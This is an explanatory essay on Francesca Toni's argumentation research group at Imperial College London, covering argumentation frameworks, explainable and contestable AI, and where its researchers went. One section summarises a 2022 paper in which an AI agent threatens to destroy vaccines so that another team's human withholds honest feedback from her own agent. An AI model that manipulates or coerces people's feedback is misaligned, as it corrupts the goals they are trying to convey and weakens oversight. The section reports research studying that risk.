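# Francesca Toni's influence through the Computational Logic and Argumentation group at Imperial College London

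## The group, its aims and the ideas it works with

Francesca Toni is an Italian computer scientist and Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London. In 2010 she founded the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg) in Imperial's Department of Computing. The group works on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons for and against claims as a graph and calculates which claims can be accepted. Much of its recent work applies this to explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output. The group promotes the idea that AI systems should explain and defend their outputs through explicit arguments. Most of AI has taken a different approach since 2010. The dominant systems are neural networks, which learn huge tables of numbers from data and contain nothing that looks like an argument. It is easier to tell how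 much the group has published about its idea than how much the idea has influenced work on these systems.

### Toni, CLArg and its funding

Toni was working on argumentation long before the group existed. She took her doctorate at Imperial in 1995 under Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming (writing programs as logical rules), and returned as a lecturer in 2000. Much of the field still builds on Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Kakas, Kowalski and Toni had pointed out that an existing framework for logic programming was a form of argumentation, and Dung names this observation as a major source of inspiration. Part of Toni's influence therefore predates CLArg.

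CLArg's home page, *Computational Logic and Argumentation*, lists three research themes: computational argumentation, argument mining and explainable AI. Computational argumentation dates from the early 1990s, when it brought together several older ways of modelling non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments, their parts and the relations between them in text. Both support explainable AI, since mining can supply a graph of arguments that computational argumentation can evaluate and turn into an explanation. In a longer statement of its aims, CLArg mentions fake news detection, review aggregation, healthcare and law as applications.

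Two large grants fund the work on explanation. One pays for Toni's research chair, which is sponsored by the Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan. Imperial College London's *Projects* page dates it from October 2020 to September 2025. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Francesca Toni*, the aim was to let people question a machine's explanations and give feedback on them, rather than only receive them. The Academy expected uses in finance, such as fighting money laundering and helping customers to invest.

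The other grant is ADIX ("Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations"), for which the European Research Council awarded Toni €2.5 million. The project ran from October 2021 to September 2026. When Imperial announced the award, Brogan quoted Toni in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible for health* as saying that the opacity of most data-driven AI causes mistrust and raises doubts about whether it meets legal and ethical standards. She also criticises existing explanation methods, most of which relate an output only to the inputs (the bank refused the loan because the income was low) and leave out what happened in between. In ADIX's terms, such explanations are shallow. They are also static, because the person who receives one cannot respond to it.

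The European Commission's research database, in CORDIS's *Argumentation-based Deep Interactive EXplanations(ADIX)*, records three objectives:

1. To define a general-purpose formal theory of deep, interactive explanation based on argumentation.
2. To deploy such explanations across a range of settings typical of today's data-driven AI, in order to test the theory and improve it.
3. To demonstrate that the approach applies to real settings of social importance, particularly healthcare and law.

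Imperial College London describes the plan in more practical terms. The researchers would first describe a model's inner workings as arguments, then build exchanges between people and machines on that description, and finally turn human feedback into "wrappers". A wrapper is a layer around a model that corrects its future outputs. The researchers would leave the model itself unchanged because the feedback may also be biased or wrong, and a data analyst may need to step in.

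The latest report on CORDIS as of March 2026, six months before the grant ended, covered April 2023 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the team had developed SpArX, a method that extracts argumentation frameworks from neural networks, and extended it to image classification. They had also run a user study on explanations for QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and had worked with data on brain cancer, contract law, reoffending and welfare benefits, and with X-ray images for pneumonia and osteoarthritis. The feedback methods and the case studies meant to show all the parts of the theory working together were still in progress. This suggests that in late 2024 the second objective was well advanced, while the third had produced separate trials but no full demonstration.

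Later work has moved towards large language models. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web-based system for yes-or-no questions that combines these models with computational argumentation. The system shows the arguments behind an answer, and users can challenge the ones they think are mistaken. This is a small example of contestable AI. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the group's general case for such AI.

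### Which arguments stand

The simplest argumentation framework has two ingredients: a set of arguments, and a relation of attack between them. Dung treated each argument as an abstract entity. Its wording plays no part in the calculation, and all that matters is which arguments attack which. Take three arguments about a patient:

- a: She should take the new drug.
- b: The new drug reacts badly with another medicine she takes.
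- c: She stopped taking that medicine last month.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A semantics is a rule that determines which arguments a reasonable person should accept in any framework. The most cautious of the standard semantics yields the grounded extension, the set of arguments that one cannot avoid accepting. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) gives a simple procedure for finding it. One first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. One then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In the example, one accepts c because nothing attacks it, and rejects b because c attacks it. One then accepts a because b was its only attacker, so the grounded extension is {a, c}.

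Dung's mathematical definition gives the same result. A set S defends an argument if S attacks everything that attacks the argument, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Applying F repeatedly from the empty set produces it here. The first step gives F(∅) = {c}, because c has no attackers. The second gives F({c}) = {a, c}, because c defends a against b. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c}.

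The procedure can also end without accepting any argument. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and another concludes that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other, so neither is accepted and the grounded extension is empty. A bolder rule, the preferred semantics, gives two alternative answers, each accepting one of the arguments. The graph does not determine which rule to use, so the system's designer has to choose.

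The graph is useful for explanation because it records why a claim survived. If someone asks why the patient should take the drug, the system can present the chain as a short dispute, with the claim, the objection and the reply. Alternatively, it can show that removing c would reverse the verdict, because b would then stand and a would fall. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Toni co-wrote, documents both forms of explanation among many others.

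Baroni and colleagues treat the construction of arguments and attacks as a separate step, which they say is far from trivial. An expert can write out three arguments by hand, but explaining a trained model requires extracting arguments from it, and the grounded extension is only as good as the resulting graph.

### Arguments with strengths

In an attack-only framework, a weak objection defeats a claim just as a strong one does. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) allows for degrees of strength. It is "bipolar" because arguments can support as well as attack each other, and "quantitative" because each argument a has a base score β(a) between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. In the weighted version, every relation from an argument b to an argument a also has a weight w(b, a), positive for support and negative for attack.

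A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Several exist, and they combine the strengths differently, some by adding, others by multiplying or by taking the maximum. The one that matters most for neural networks comes from Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*:

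strength(a) = logistic( ln( β(a) / (1 − β(a)) ) + Σ w(b, a) × strength(b) )

The sum runs over every supporter and attacker b of the argument a. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The logarithm does the reverse for the base score, putting it on a scale where support and attack can be added. An argument with no supporters or attackers therefore keeps its base score.

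Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.5, with weights of +1 and −1. The base score contributes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, the supporter adds 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 0.5, for a total of 0.3. Since logistic(0.3) is about 0.57, the claim's strength rises slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.57. With a base score of 0.8, the same two arguments would raise it only to about 0.84, because the logistic function flattens near the top of the scale.

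The example also shows the effect of challenging an argument. If someone demonstrates that the attacker rests on an error, its strength drops to 0 and the claim's strength rises to about 0.69. If the supporter loses all its strength instead, the claim's strength falls to about 0.38. A system that accepts claims above 0.5 would then reverse its decision, and anyone could trace the reversal to a single argument. This traceability is much of the approach's appeal to researchers who want people to be able to correct machines.

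When the graph has no loops, one pass through it computes every strength, in time proportional to the size of the graph. When it has loops, some strengths depend on each other, and repeated updating may never settle. Potyka proves that it settles if the largest weight times the largest number of arguments bearing directly on any one argument is below 4. This limit is close to tight, since in one of his examples the product is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and the strengths start swinging between two states after about a hundred rounds.

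Potyka's formula is also the calculation inside a simple neural network. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a function, such as the logistic function, to the total. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple network made of successive layers of neurons, is therefore a QBAF in which neurons are arguments, positive weights are supports and negative weights are attacks. The match is exact, but Potyka wrote that such networks remain difficult to understand as argument graphs "due to their size and density". They can contain thousands of neurons, each connected to hundreds of others.

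### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanation

How much an argumentative explanation should be trusted depends on how it relates to the model. Čyras and colleagues call an explanation intrinsic if the model already reasons by arguments. One of their examples is a film recommender that did not suggest *Hulk* to a user named Ana because an undefeated argument against the film attacked the argument for recommending it. The explanation consists of the arguments that produced the decision, which leaves little room for it to differ from the model's reasoning. The drawback is that someone must first build the model out of arguments.

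Post-hoc explanations are for models that do not themselves use argumentation. Researchers build an argumentation framework afterwards to represent the model, and Čyras and colleagues distinguish complete representations from approximate ones. Google's PageRank algorithm, which scores web pages by the links between them, has a complete representation in which pages and links become arguments and the algorithm's scores become the arguments' strengths. Approximate frameworks capture only part of what the model does, so they can be clear and persuasive and still misdescribe it. This raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

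The survey's overview covers 24 approaches, of which nine are intrinsic, nine complete and six approximate. Only two explain neural networks, and both are approximate. Čyras and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the strongest demand for explanation came from machine learning, where argumentation had been used only sparingly. SpArX was one response, and Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) describe it as in the spirit of the approximate post-hoc methods.

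### What would count as influence

The group has influence to the extent that its work leads people outside it to do things they would probably not have done otherwise. They might build explanations from argumentation frameworks or use the group's methods in a hospital. Serious criticism would also count, because it would show that the critics had noticed those methods.

CLArg's influence is hard to isolate because the whole field shares the same basic tools. Dung devised his frameworks at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, and a paper that computes a grounded extension does not draw on CLArg's work in particular. The case for the group's influence is stronger with QBAFs. Potyka was at the University of Stuttgart when he published his semantics, but his definition of a QBAF resembles one that Toni had published with Pietro Baroni and Antonio Rago, and she co-wrote all three application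 papers he cites to show QBAFs working with machine learning. This is fairly clear evidence of influence, although it is less independent because Potyka later became her co-author. Counting the group's own work can also exaggerate its influence, since Toni is an author of at least nine of the 24 approaches in the 2021 survey.

Several kinds of evidence bear on Toni's influence. Careers show where researchers went after CLArg trained or hosted them, but they show the influence of its ideas only if the researchers kept working with arguments. Publications and events are better evidence, provided that the people behind them are not the group and its regular collaborators. Honours are weaker evidence. IJCAI's *Future Conferences* page names Toni as conference chair of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a major AI conference in Bremen, which is good evidence of her standing among AI researchers but not of what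 they have taken from her work. Experiments are less direct evidence of influence. A good result on a neural network does not prove that anyone outside Imperial has adopted the method, but a method that fails on the models people actually use is unlikely to spread.

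## Where the group's researchers went and what they worked on

Kristijonas Čyras, Oana Cocarascu, Antonio Rago and Nico Potyka worked with Toni at Imperial and continued to work on argumentation in later posts. Francesco Leofante and Francis Rhys Ward also worked with her there, but became known for their work on other subjects.

### Training, hosting and current posts

Cocarascu is the clearest example of a researcher Toni trained. According to Imperial College London, she did her doctorate under Toni from 2015 to 2019, with a thesis on generating argumentation frameworks from text, and has taught at King's College London since July 2020. She still works in the field. King's College London's *Bogdan Grecu* lists her as the main supervisor of a thesis on argument mining.

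Rago is also at King's, where he is a Lecturer in Computer Science. He was publishing with Toni by 2017 and was in her department in 2023. He describes his current research as explainable AI, particularly methods that use computational argumentation, with applications including healthcare and Formula One race strategy.

Čyras worked at Imperial on argumentation for clinical decisions and legal reasoning, as he explains in Imperial College London's *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He also led the development of a system that explains why bills pass or fail in the UK Parliament. By 2021 he had moved to Ericsson Research, the telecoms company's research arm, though his post in 2026 is uncertain. He continued to publish on argumentation after the move. CORDIS lists a 2023 paper on forecasting by argumentation and a 2024 paper on quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks (QBAFs) that he wrote with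 Toni and others.

Potyka was already a trained researcher when he came to Imperial. He had published on probabilistic logic by 2015, and he was at Stuttgart when he translated neural networks into QBAFs. He later moved to Cardiff University, and Imperial's *People* page still lists him as an Honorary Research Fellow on ADIX.

Leofante had also done research before he arrived, mostly on planning for robots and on verifying neural networks, which means proving mathematically that they behave as required. His Imperial fellowship ran from August 2022 to August 2026. According to REAL Lab, the research group he directs, he became an Assistant Professor at Imperial in September 2025.

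Ward took his doctorate at Imperial between 2020 and 2025. Imperial's *Current members* lists him among the graduates of Francesco Belardinelli, whose group applies formal methods to AI, so counting him simply as a CLArg graduate would be misleading. He is now research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London.

The four who stayed with argumentation are good evidence that Toni's group produces and attracts people who keep using its ideas. They are weaker evidence that the ideas have spread, because all four have kept publishing with Toni, and Cocarascu, Rago and Potyka have all held honorary posts at Imperial. People who leave argumentation for unrelated jobs are also harder to trace, so these six prominent researchers are not a random sample.

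### Past cases as arguments

Case-based reasoning decides a new case by looking at how similar past cases turned out. In 2016 Čyras, Ken Satoh and Toni turned it into a form of argumentation. In the basic version, which *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) outlines, each case is a set of features with one of two outcomes. The method has four steps:

1. Treat every past case as an argument for its outcome. Choose one outcome as the default, and add an argument for it that has no features.
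2. Let a more specific case attack a more general one if their outcomes differ. A case is more specific if it has all the other's features and at least one more. Leave out the attack if another case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two.
3. Add the new case, and let it attack every past case that is irrelevant to it because it has a feature the new case lacks.
4. Compute the grounded extension. If it contains the default argument, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise it gets the other one.

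Suppose a bank refuses loans by default. It once granted a loan to an applicant with the features {income} and refused a loan to an applicant with {income, debt}. The {income} case attacks the default because it is more specific and has a different outcome. The {income, debt} case attacks the {income} case for the same reason, but it does not attack the default, since both have refusal as their outcome.

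The first new applicant has an income and no debt. The past case with debt is irrelevant to her, so her case attacks and defeats it. The {income} case then has no undefeated attacker, so it defeats the default, and the bank grants the loan.

The second applicant has an income, a debt and a house. No past applicant had exactly these features, but he has all the features of both past cases, so both are relevant and his case attacks neither. Nothing attacks the {income, debt} case, so it defeats the {income} case. The default therefore remains in place, and the bank refuses the loan.

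The chain of attacks also serves as an explanation that the applicant can contest without knowing any statistics. If he found an earlier applicant with an income, a debt and a house who got a loan, that case would defeat the {income, debt} case. The {income} case would then stand again, and the bank would have to grant the loan.

The default matters most when there are no relevant precedents. Neither past case is relevant to someone with a debt and no income, so the bank would refuse her only because refusal is the default. If granting were the default, it would lend to her on the same record. *Cautious Monotonicity* fairly describes the default as embedding "a sort of bias", though anyone can see this bias.

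Cocarascu helped connect this method to machine learning. She wrote *Explanatory Predictions with Artificial Neural Networks and Argumentation* (2018) with Čyras and Toni. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists a 2020 paper by the three of them and Andria Stylianou on predictions that argumentation can explain. Later versions of the method do not require cases to be sets of features. In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024), for example, any partial order on the cases can determine which ones attack which.

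Such comparisons require cases to be described in a suitable form, which photographs and legal documents lack. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines the method with slot attention, a neural network technique that separates an image into objects. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for cases that have not been broken down into features. Both papers suggest that the 2016 method is still useful, but errors in a neural network's interpretation of a case would carry over into the argumentation.

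### Exchanging arguments with a machine

Researchers on ADIX criticised most explanations because people cannot respond to them. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes a way they could. A human and a machine disagree about whether a claim holds, and each has a private QBAF about it. They take turns adding attacks or supports to a shared graph. Each learns the other's new arguments but decides privately what base score to give them. The exchange ends when they agree or neither has anything to add.

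The paper's worked example uses abstract arguments, but it is easier to follow if the claim is that a film is worth recommending. Both parties know that the acting is weak, which attacks the claim, and that the script is good, which supports it. The machine also knows that several critics panned the lead actor, which supports the point about the acting. The human has two arguments the machine lacks:

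- The critics saw a badly dubbed version. This attacks the point about the acting.
- The script won a prize. This supports the point about the script.

The example uses a gradual semantics named DF-QuAD. When an argument has one attacker of strength A and one supporter of strength S, it works as follows:

- If A is at least S, strength = β × (1 − (A − S)).
- If S is greater than A, strength = β + (1 − β) × (S − A).

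For the machine, the claim has a base score of 0.7, the point about the acting has a strength of 0.92 and the point about the script has a strength of 0.4. The claim's strength is therefore 0.7 × (1 − 0.52), or about 0.34. With the human's scores, it is about 0.71. Both accept a claim if its strength is above 0.5, so only the human accepts this one.

The machine brings up the critics, but the human gives this argument a base score of only 0.2 and still accepts the claim at about 0.65. If the human had given the argument a base score of 1, the claim would have fallen to about 0.43 and the two would have agreed not to recommend the film.

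It is now the human's turn. The dubbing argument is stronger than the prize argument, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the critics' views largely cancel it out, so it would raise the machine's score for the claim only to 0.42. The prize argument raises the score to about 0.55, which ends the disagreement. In this case, the human therefore succeeds by choosing the argument with the largest expected effect on the claim, and would fail by choosing the strongest one.

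Rago and colleagues then simulated 1,000 exchanges for each of several settings. They randomly generated graphs of 30 arguments and gave each side 15. The "human" was also a program, and in the settings below it took 0.2 off the score of every argument it learned, to imitate confirmation bias. "Greedy" means choosing the strongest available argument, and "planning" means choosing the one with the largest expected effect.

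| Machine's behaviour | Human's behaviour | Base score the machine gives to human arguments | Disagreements resolved | Resolved in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four direct arguments | Silent | Not applicable | 8.6% | 100% |
| Greedy | Planning | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Greedy | Planning | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Greedy | Planning | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Planning | Planning | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

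The last column gives a share of the resolved disagreements only. The silent human represents someone who receives a conventional explanation and cannot reply. Such explanations rarely changed the simulated human's mind. Two-way exchanges led to agreement much more often, but most of the improvement came from the machine adopting the human's view. A machine that gave every human argument the maximum score reached agreement most often, and in four out of five of those agreements it had adopted the human's view.

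The resolution rate is therefore a doubtful measure of a good explanation. The random arguments had no content and neither side was right, so the simulation cannot show whether a machine is accepting a correction or a mistake. If a doctor talked a machine out of a correct diagnosis, that would also count as a success. The framework also assumes that both sides tell the truth and agree on which arguments attack or support which, but real people often disagree about those relations. Rago and colleagues have shown that such exchanges can be defined precisely and that the choice of argument matters, but not that people would find the exchanges useful.

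### Explanations that survive a change of model

Leofante mainly works on counterfactual explanations, which show a person what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned £30,000. Such advice is useful only if it still holds when she acts on it, but banks retrain their models, and a small change in a model can make the advice wrong.

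A deliberately simple model shows the problem. Let the bank measure income and debt in units of £10,000 and approve a loan if

0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt ≥ 1.

An applicant who earns £25,000 and owes £10,000 scores 0.75, so the bank refuses her. The smallest rise in income that would get her accepted takes her to £30,000 and a score of exactly 1. Suppose that retraining can move each weight by up to 0.05. In the worst case, the weight on income falls to 0.45 and the weight on debt rises to 0.55. She then scores 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 = 0.8, and the bank refuses her again even though she raised her income by the amount it asked for.

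A robust explanation allows for this by treating each weight as a range and giving an income that secures approval even in the worst case. Here that income is about £34,500. The applicant gets a guarantee, but she has to earn another £4,500 for it. If the bank's model then hardly changes, she will have earned more than she needed to.

The worst case is obvious with one equation, but in a neural network the ranges have to pass through many layers of neurons. Finding the worst case then becomes a verification problem, and Leofante was already working on verification. He says in *ConTrust*, the description of his fellowship project, that he planned to extend verification techniques for this purpose. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which he wrote with Junqi Jiang, Rago and Toni, belongs to this line of work. Some of his later papers, with other co-authors,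 offer probabilistic guarantees instead.

None of this requires an argumentation framework, and his publications mostly confirm that argumentation has had little influence on his main subject. Of the 12 works he lists under ConTrust, only one has argumentation in its title, as do four of the about 30 works of his that REAL Lab lists from 2023 onwards. One of those four is the group's 2024 paper on contestable AI, and two present versions of a method that uses argumentation when several equally good models disagree about the same person.

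However, argumentation does not appear in any of the titles REAL Lab lists from before his fellowship, and the lab now offers it as a doctoral topic, so it is reasonable to credit Toni's group with this second interest. CORDIS also counts four of the papers on robust counterfactuals among the results of ADIX, so Toni's grant for argumentation helped to produce good work on explanation that did not use argumentation.

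### Ward and the manipulation of human feedback

Ward's work is further from argumentation. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies AI agents that learn their goals by observing people. Earlier research had considered an agent that manipulates its own user to make its goal easier to reach. The paper points out that when there are several agents, one may gain by manipulating another agent's user, because this changes the goal the other agent learns.

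Their example has two teams, each with a human and an AI agent, and two types of vaccine. Each human's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and a team's reward is

R = θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type. The humans know their own θ, but the agents have to infer it from what the humans tell them. The agents can then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human does best to give in and withhold honest feedback, so her own agent never learns what she wants.

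The proposed remedy is the Shared Value Prior, an assumption built into the agents that all humans want similar things. In the example, this means the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the humans say they prefer different types, one θ must be above 1/2 and the other below it, so both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. In that range, 90 vaccines of one type are worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50, while 50 of each are always worth exactly 50. An honest answer from the other human therefore helps the threatening agent choose correctly for its own team, and a threat would destroy that information.

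Ward and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the assumption may be false and that an agent that wants information may interrogate people to get it. When Ward posted a summary online, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this was "a temporary solution at best", since an agent that has learned all it can about its goal has no more reason to listen. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, replied that he was not sure he endorsed the assumption, but thought it "the right type of solution". Shah's objection seems correct, but the problem the paper describes does not depend on the solution and is its more lasting contribution.

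Argumentation played no visible part in this work. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an earlier talk by Ward (2021), uses the causal influence diagram as its formal tool. This is a graph of chance events, decisions and rewards, whose arrows show influence or what an agent can observe, rather than attacks or supports between arguments. None of the 12 works the 2022 paper cites is about argumentation, and CORDIS lists nothing by Ward among ADIX's results. Ward, Toni and others also wrote *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), on defining AI deception.

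His move into AI safety probably had other sources. *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, dates his work on the risks of artificial general intelligence from 2019, the year before he began his doctorate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward*, he attributes his interest to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and to his belief that the long-term future is enormously valuable. He spent a summer at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped to fund the 2022 paper, and later worked at organisations including Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

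During his doctorate, Ward praised his supervisors for good mentorship and the freedom to pursue his own technical interests (Safe and Trusted AI CDT, *Francis Rhys Ward*). If Toni influenced him, it was probably by helping him develop ideas he already had. Nothing in his career suggests that his concern about AI came from her, or that he took up her interest in argumentation.

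## How far other researchers took up the ideas

Many researchers outside Imperial build explanations from arguments. It is harder to find papers that use CLArg's work, such as quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks (QBAFs), but have no co-author from the group.

### Surveys and workshops

The 2021 survey by Čyras and colleagues covers 24 approaches, which give a rough picture of the field at that time. Toni co-wrote at least nine of them. At least two others involved Xiuyi Fan, who had published with her on explanation in 2015, and twelve involved neither Toni nor Fan. Čyras and colleagues chose the examples themselves, and people tend to know their own work best, so the group's share of the field was probably smaller than its share of the survey.

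None of the twelve outside approaches used QBAFs or assumption-based argumentation (ABA). In ABA, which Toni helped to develop in the 1990s, arguments are deductions from rules and assumptions. Toni co-authored both of the approaches that did use QBAFs. In 2021, many outside researchers were working on the same problem as CLArg, but there is little sign that they had taken their methods from the group.

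Some other researchers had their own traditions of work on argumentation. Argentine researchers developed defeasible logic programming, which checks whether a conclusion survives the counterarguments that other rules can produce, and used it to build the film recommender that rejected *Hulk*. In France, Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade published a method for making and explaining decisions with arguments in 2009, the year before Toni founded CLArg. QBAFs build on earlier French work by Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex, who studied frameworks with both attack and support in 2005. *A Basic Framework for Explanations in Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2021), from Utrecht University, sets out a general scheme in which an explanation can consist of arguments for or against a claim, arguments that defend it, or the evidence behind it.

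In a second survey, *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, three researchers in Greece, Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021), make a similar case for argumentation, saying that it can show step by step how a system reached a decision and can find solutions when information conflicts. They also cover the application domains that Čyras and colleagues left out. By then the idea clearly had independent advocates, wherever they had got it from.

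The field now has its own workshop, ArgXAI (Argumentation for eXplainable AI). Rago's *Events, Awards and Activities* lists editions in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Čyras, Cocarascu and Rago, who had all worked with Toni, organised all three with Timotheus Kampik, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden. The 2024 edition accepted five of eight submissions. Toni and Potyka co-wrote two of the five, and the other three came from outside the group. In 2025 the workshop accepted six of eight, as Kampik, Rago and colleagues report in *Preface* (2025). These numbers are too small to show a trend, but the workshop evidently serves researchers outside CLArg as well.

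A workshop on argumentation and machine learning took place in the same city the day after the first ArgXAI, with different organisers. The papers in dblp's *ArgML@COMMA 2022* (2022) include one by Antonis Kakas and colleagues on gynaecological cancer and another by Utrecht researchers on explaining classifications. Kakas had worked with Toni in the 1990s, so even this workshop had some connection to her earlier influence.

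The ArgXAI organisers question how far this interest reaches. In *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?* (2025), Kampik, Rago and colleagues wrote that the core argumentation community produces most of the research and publishes it where reviewers are already "sold" on its relevance. They recommended submitting to machine learning conferences, where reviewers would need more convincing. Their criticism is credible because they have reason to want the field to succeed, and Toni commented on the text.

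### The case for contestable AI

CLArg's 2024 position paper on contestable AI responds to a need that many people outside the field recognise. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues point out that researchers have done little to work out how a computer system could support this right.

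They distinguish three things that someone might contest: an output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. Their example is a bank that uses three rules:

1. If an applicant is employed and has had no career breaks, she has continuous employment.
2. If she has continuous employment, grant the loan.
3. If she does not, refuse it.

Suppose the bank refuses an employed applicant because she has taken a career break. She can contest the refusal without being given an explanation, but knowing the reason helps. She could then show, for instance, that her employer had encouraged her to take the break for training.

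She has to see the rules the system applied to her to contest its reasoning. If her break was parental leave, the first and third rules show that the bank penalises people for taking it. An explanation that only listed "career break" as an important factor would give her less to object to. A regulator contesting the whole model would need an explanation that covered every applicant.

Contestation also requires that the system can explain itself and redress mistakes, that the person contesting it has grounds, and that the two can interact. In the example, redress could mean adding exceptions for training and parental leave to the first rule.

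The example makes a good case for contestability, but not for argumentation in particular. The bank's model consists of three readable rules, and a programmer could add the exceptions without an argumentation framework. Another of the paper's examples is FIND, which Toni developed with Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn and Lucia Specia. It uses word clouds to show people what the parts of a text classifier respond to, and lets them disable the parts they object to. People can use it to contest a whole model, but it does not involve any arguments.

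Leofante and colleagues nevertheless call argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to covering all four components. Their evidence is that researchers have already used it for each one separately. Argumentation does have the advantage that a single graph can be used to explain and correct a decision, so an attack based on parental leave would reverse the refusal and explain why. However, they acknowledge that the claim still needs evidence, and that combining the pieces into a complete system would take considerable engineering. They also accept that other techniques, such as formal verification, could help.

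Much of the earlier work the paper reviews takes a different approach. In participatory design, the people a system will affect help develop it. They might have noticed the problem with parental leave before anyone was denied a loan. Other researchers propose procedures for reviewing decisions afterwards, with representatives or group actions for people who cannot contest a decision alone.

These approaches address a question that an argumentation framework leaves open, which is who has the power to decide whether the applicant's evidence is true, how much weight it deserves and whether the bank must act on it. The applicant gains little from adding an argument to a graph if the bank can give it a base score of 0. But an appeal is hard to win without knowing the reasons for the decision, and participatory design cannot anticipate every case. Argumentation therefore seems most useful for supplying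 reasons within an appeal procedure, a more modest role than the paper claims for it.

The position has some support from outside the group. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that in 2025 Virginia Dignum and five co-authors also advocated argumentation as a basis for contesting AI decisions.

### Scoring each argument's contribution

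A large argument graph is hard to understand, so several researchers have developed ways to score how much each argument contributes to a conclusion. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, use the example of a system that classifies an animal as a zebra, a horse or a tiger. The animal has stripes and eats plants, and both features support "zebra". Eating plants supports "horse" and stripes attack it, while the reverse is true of "tiger".

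Every argument has a base score of 0.5. The DF-QuAD semantics combines the two supporters of "zebra" into 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, which gives "zebra" a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. For the other two animals, support and attack cancel out and the strength stays at 0.5. There are three main ways to score the contribution of stripes to "zebra":

- **Removal.** Delete the argument and see how far the conclusion's strength falls. Without stripes, "zebra" falls to 0.75, so stripes score 0.125.
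- **Gradient.** Change the argument's base score very slightly and measure how fast the conclusion's strength changes in response. Here the rate is 0.25.
- **Shapley value.** Average the argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could join the graph. Stripes add 0.25 if they come first and 0.125 if they come second, so they score 0.1875.

Eating plants gets the same scores for "zebra". Together, the two features raise the strength of "zebra" by 0.375, but their removal scores add up to only 0.25. Their Shapley values add up to the full 0.375, which makes them better for dividing the credit. Removal is better for showing what would happen if one argument turned out to be false.

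To explain why a system chose one answer rather than another, Yin and colleagues subtract an argument's score for the second answer from its score for the first. Using removal, stripes score 0.125 for "zebra" and −0.25 for "horse", so their contrastive score is 0.375, the whole gap between the two animals. Eating plants scores 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, which favours the horse. This is slightly odd, because both animals eat plants and most people would expect the feature to make no difference. The gradient and Shapley versions also give it a negative score.

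Subtraction reduces the number of full calculations needed, because the score for "zebra" over "tiger" equals the score for "zebra" over "horse" plus the score for "horse" over "tiger". Comparing 30 possible diagnoses would therefore take 29 full calculations for each argument, rather than one for each of the 435 pairs.

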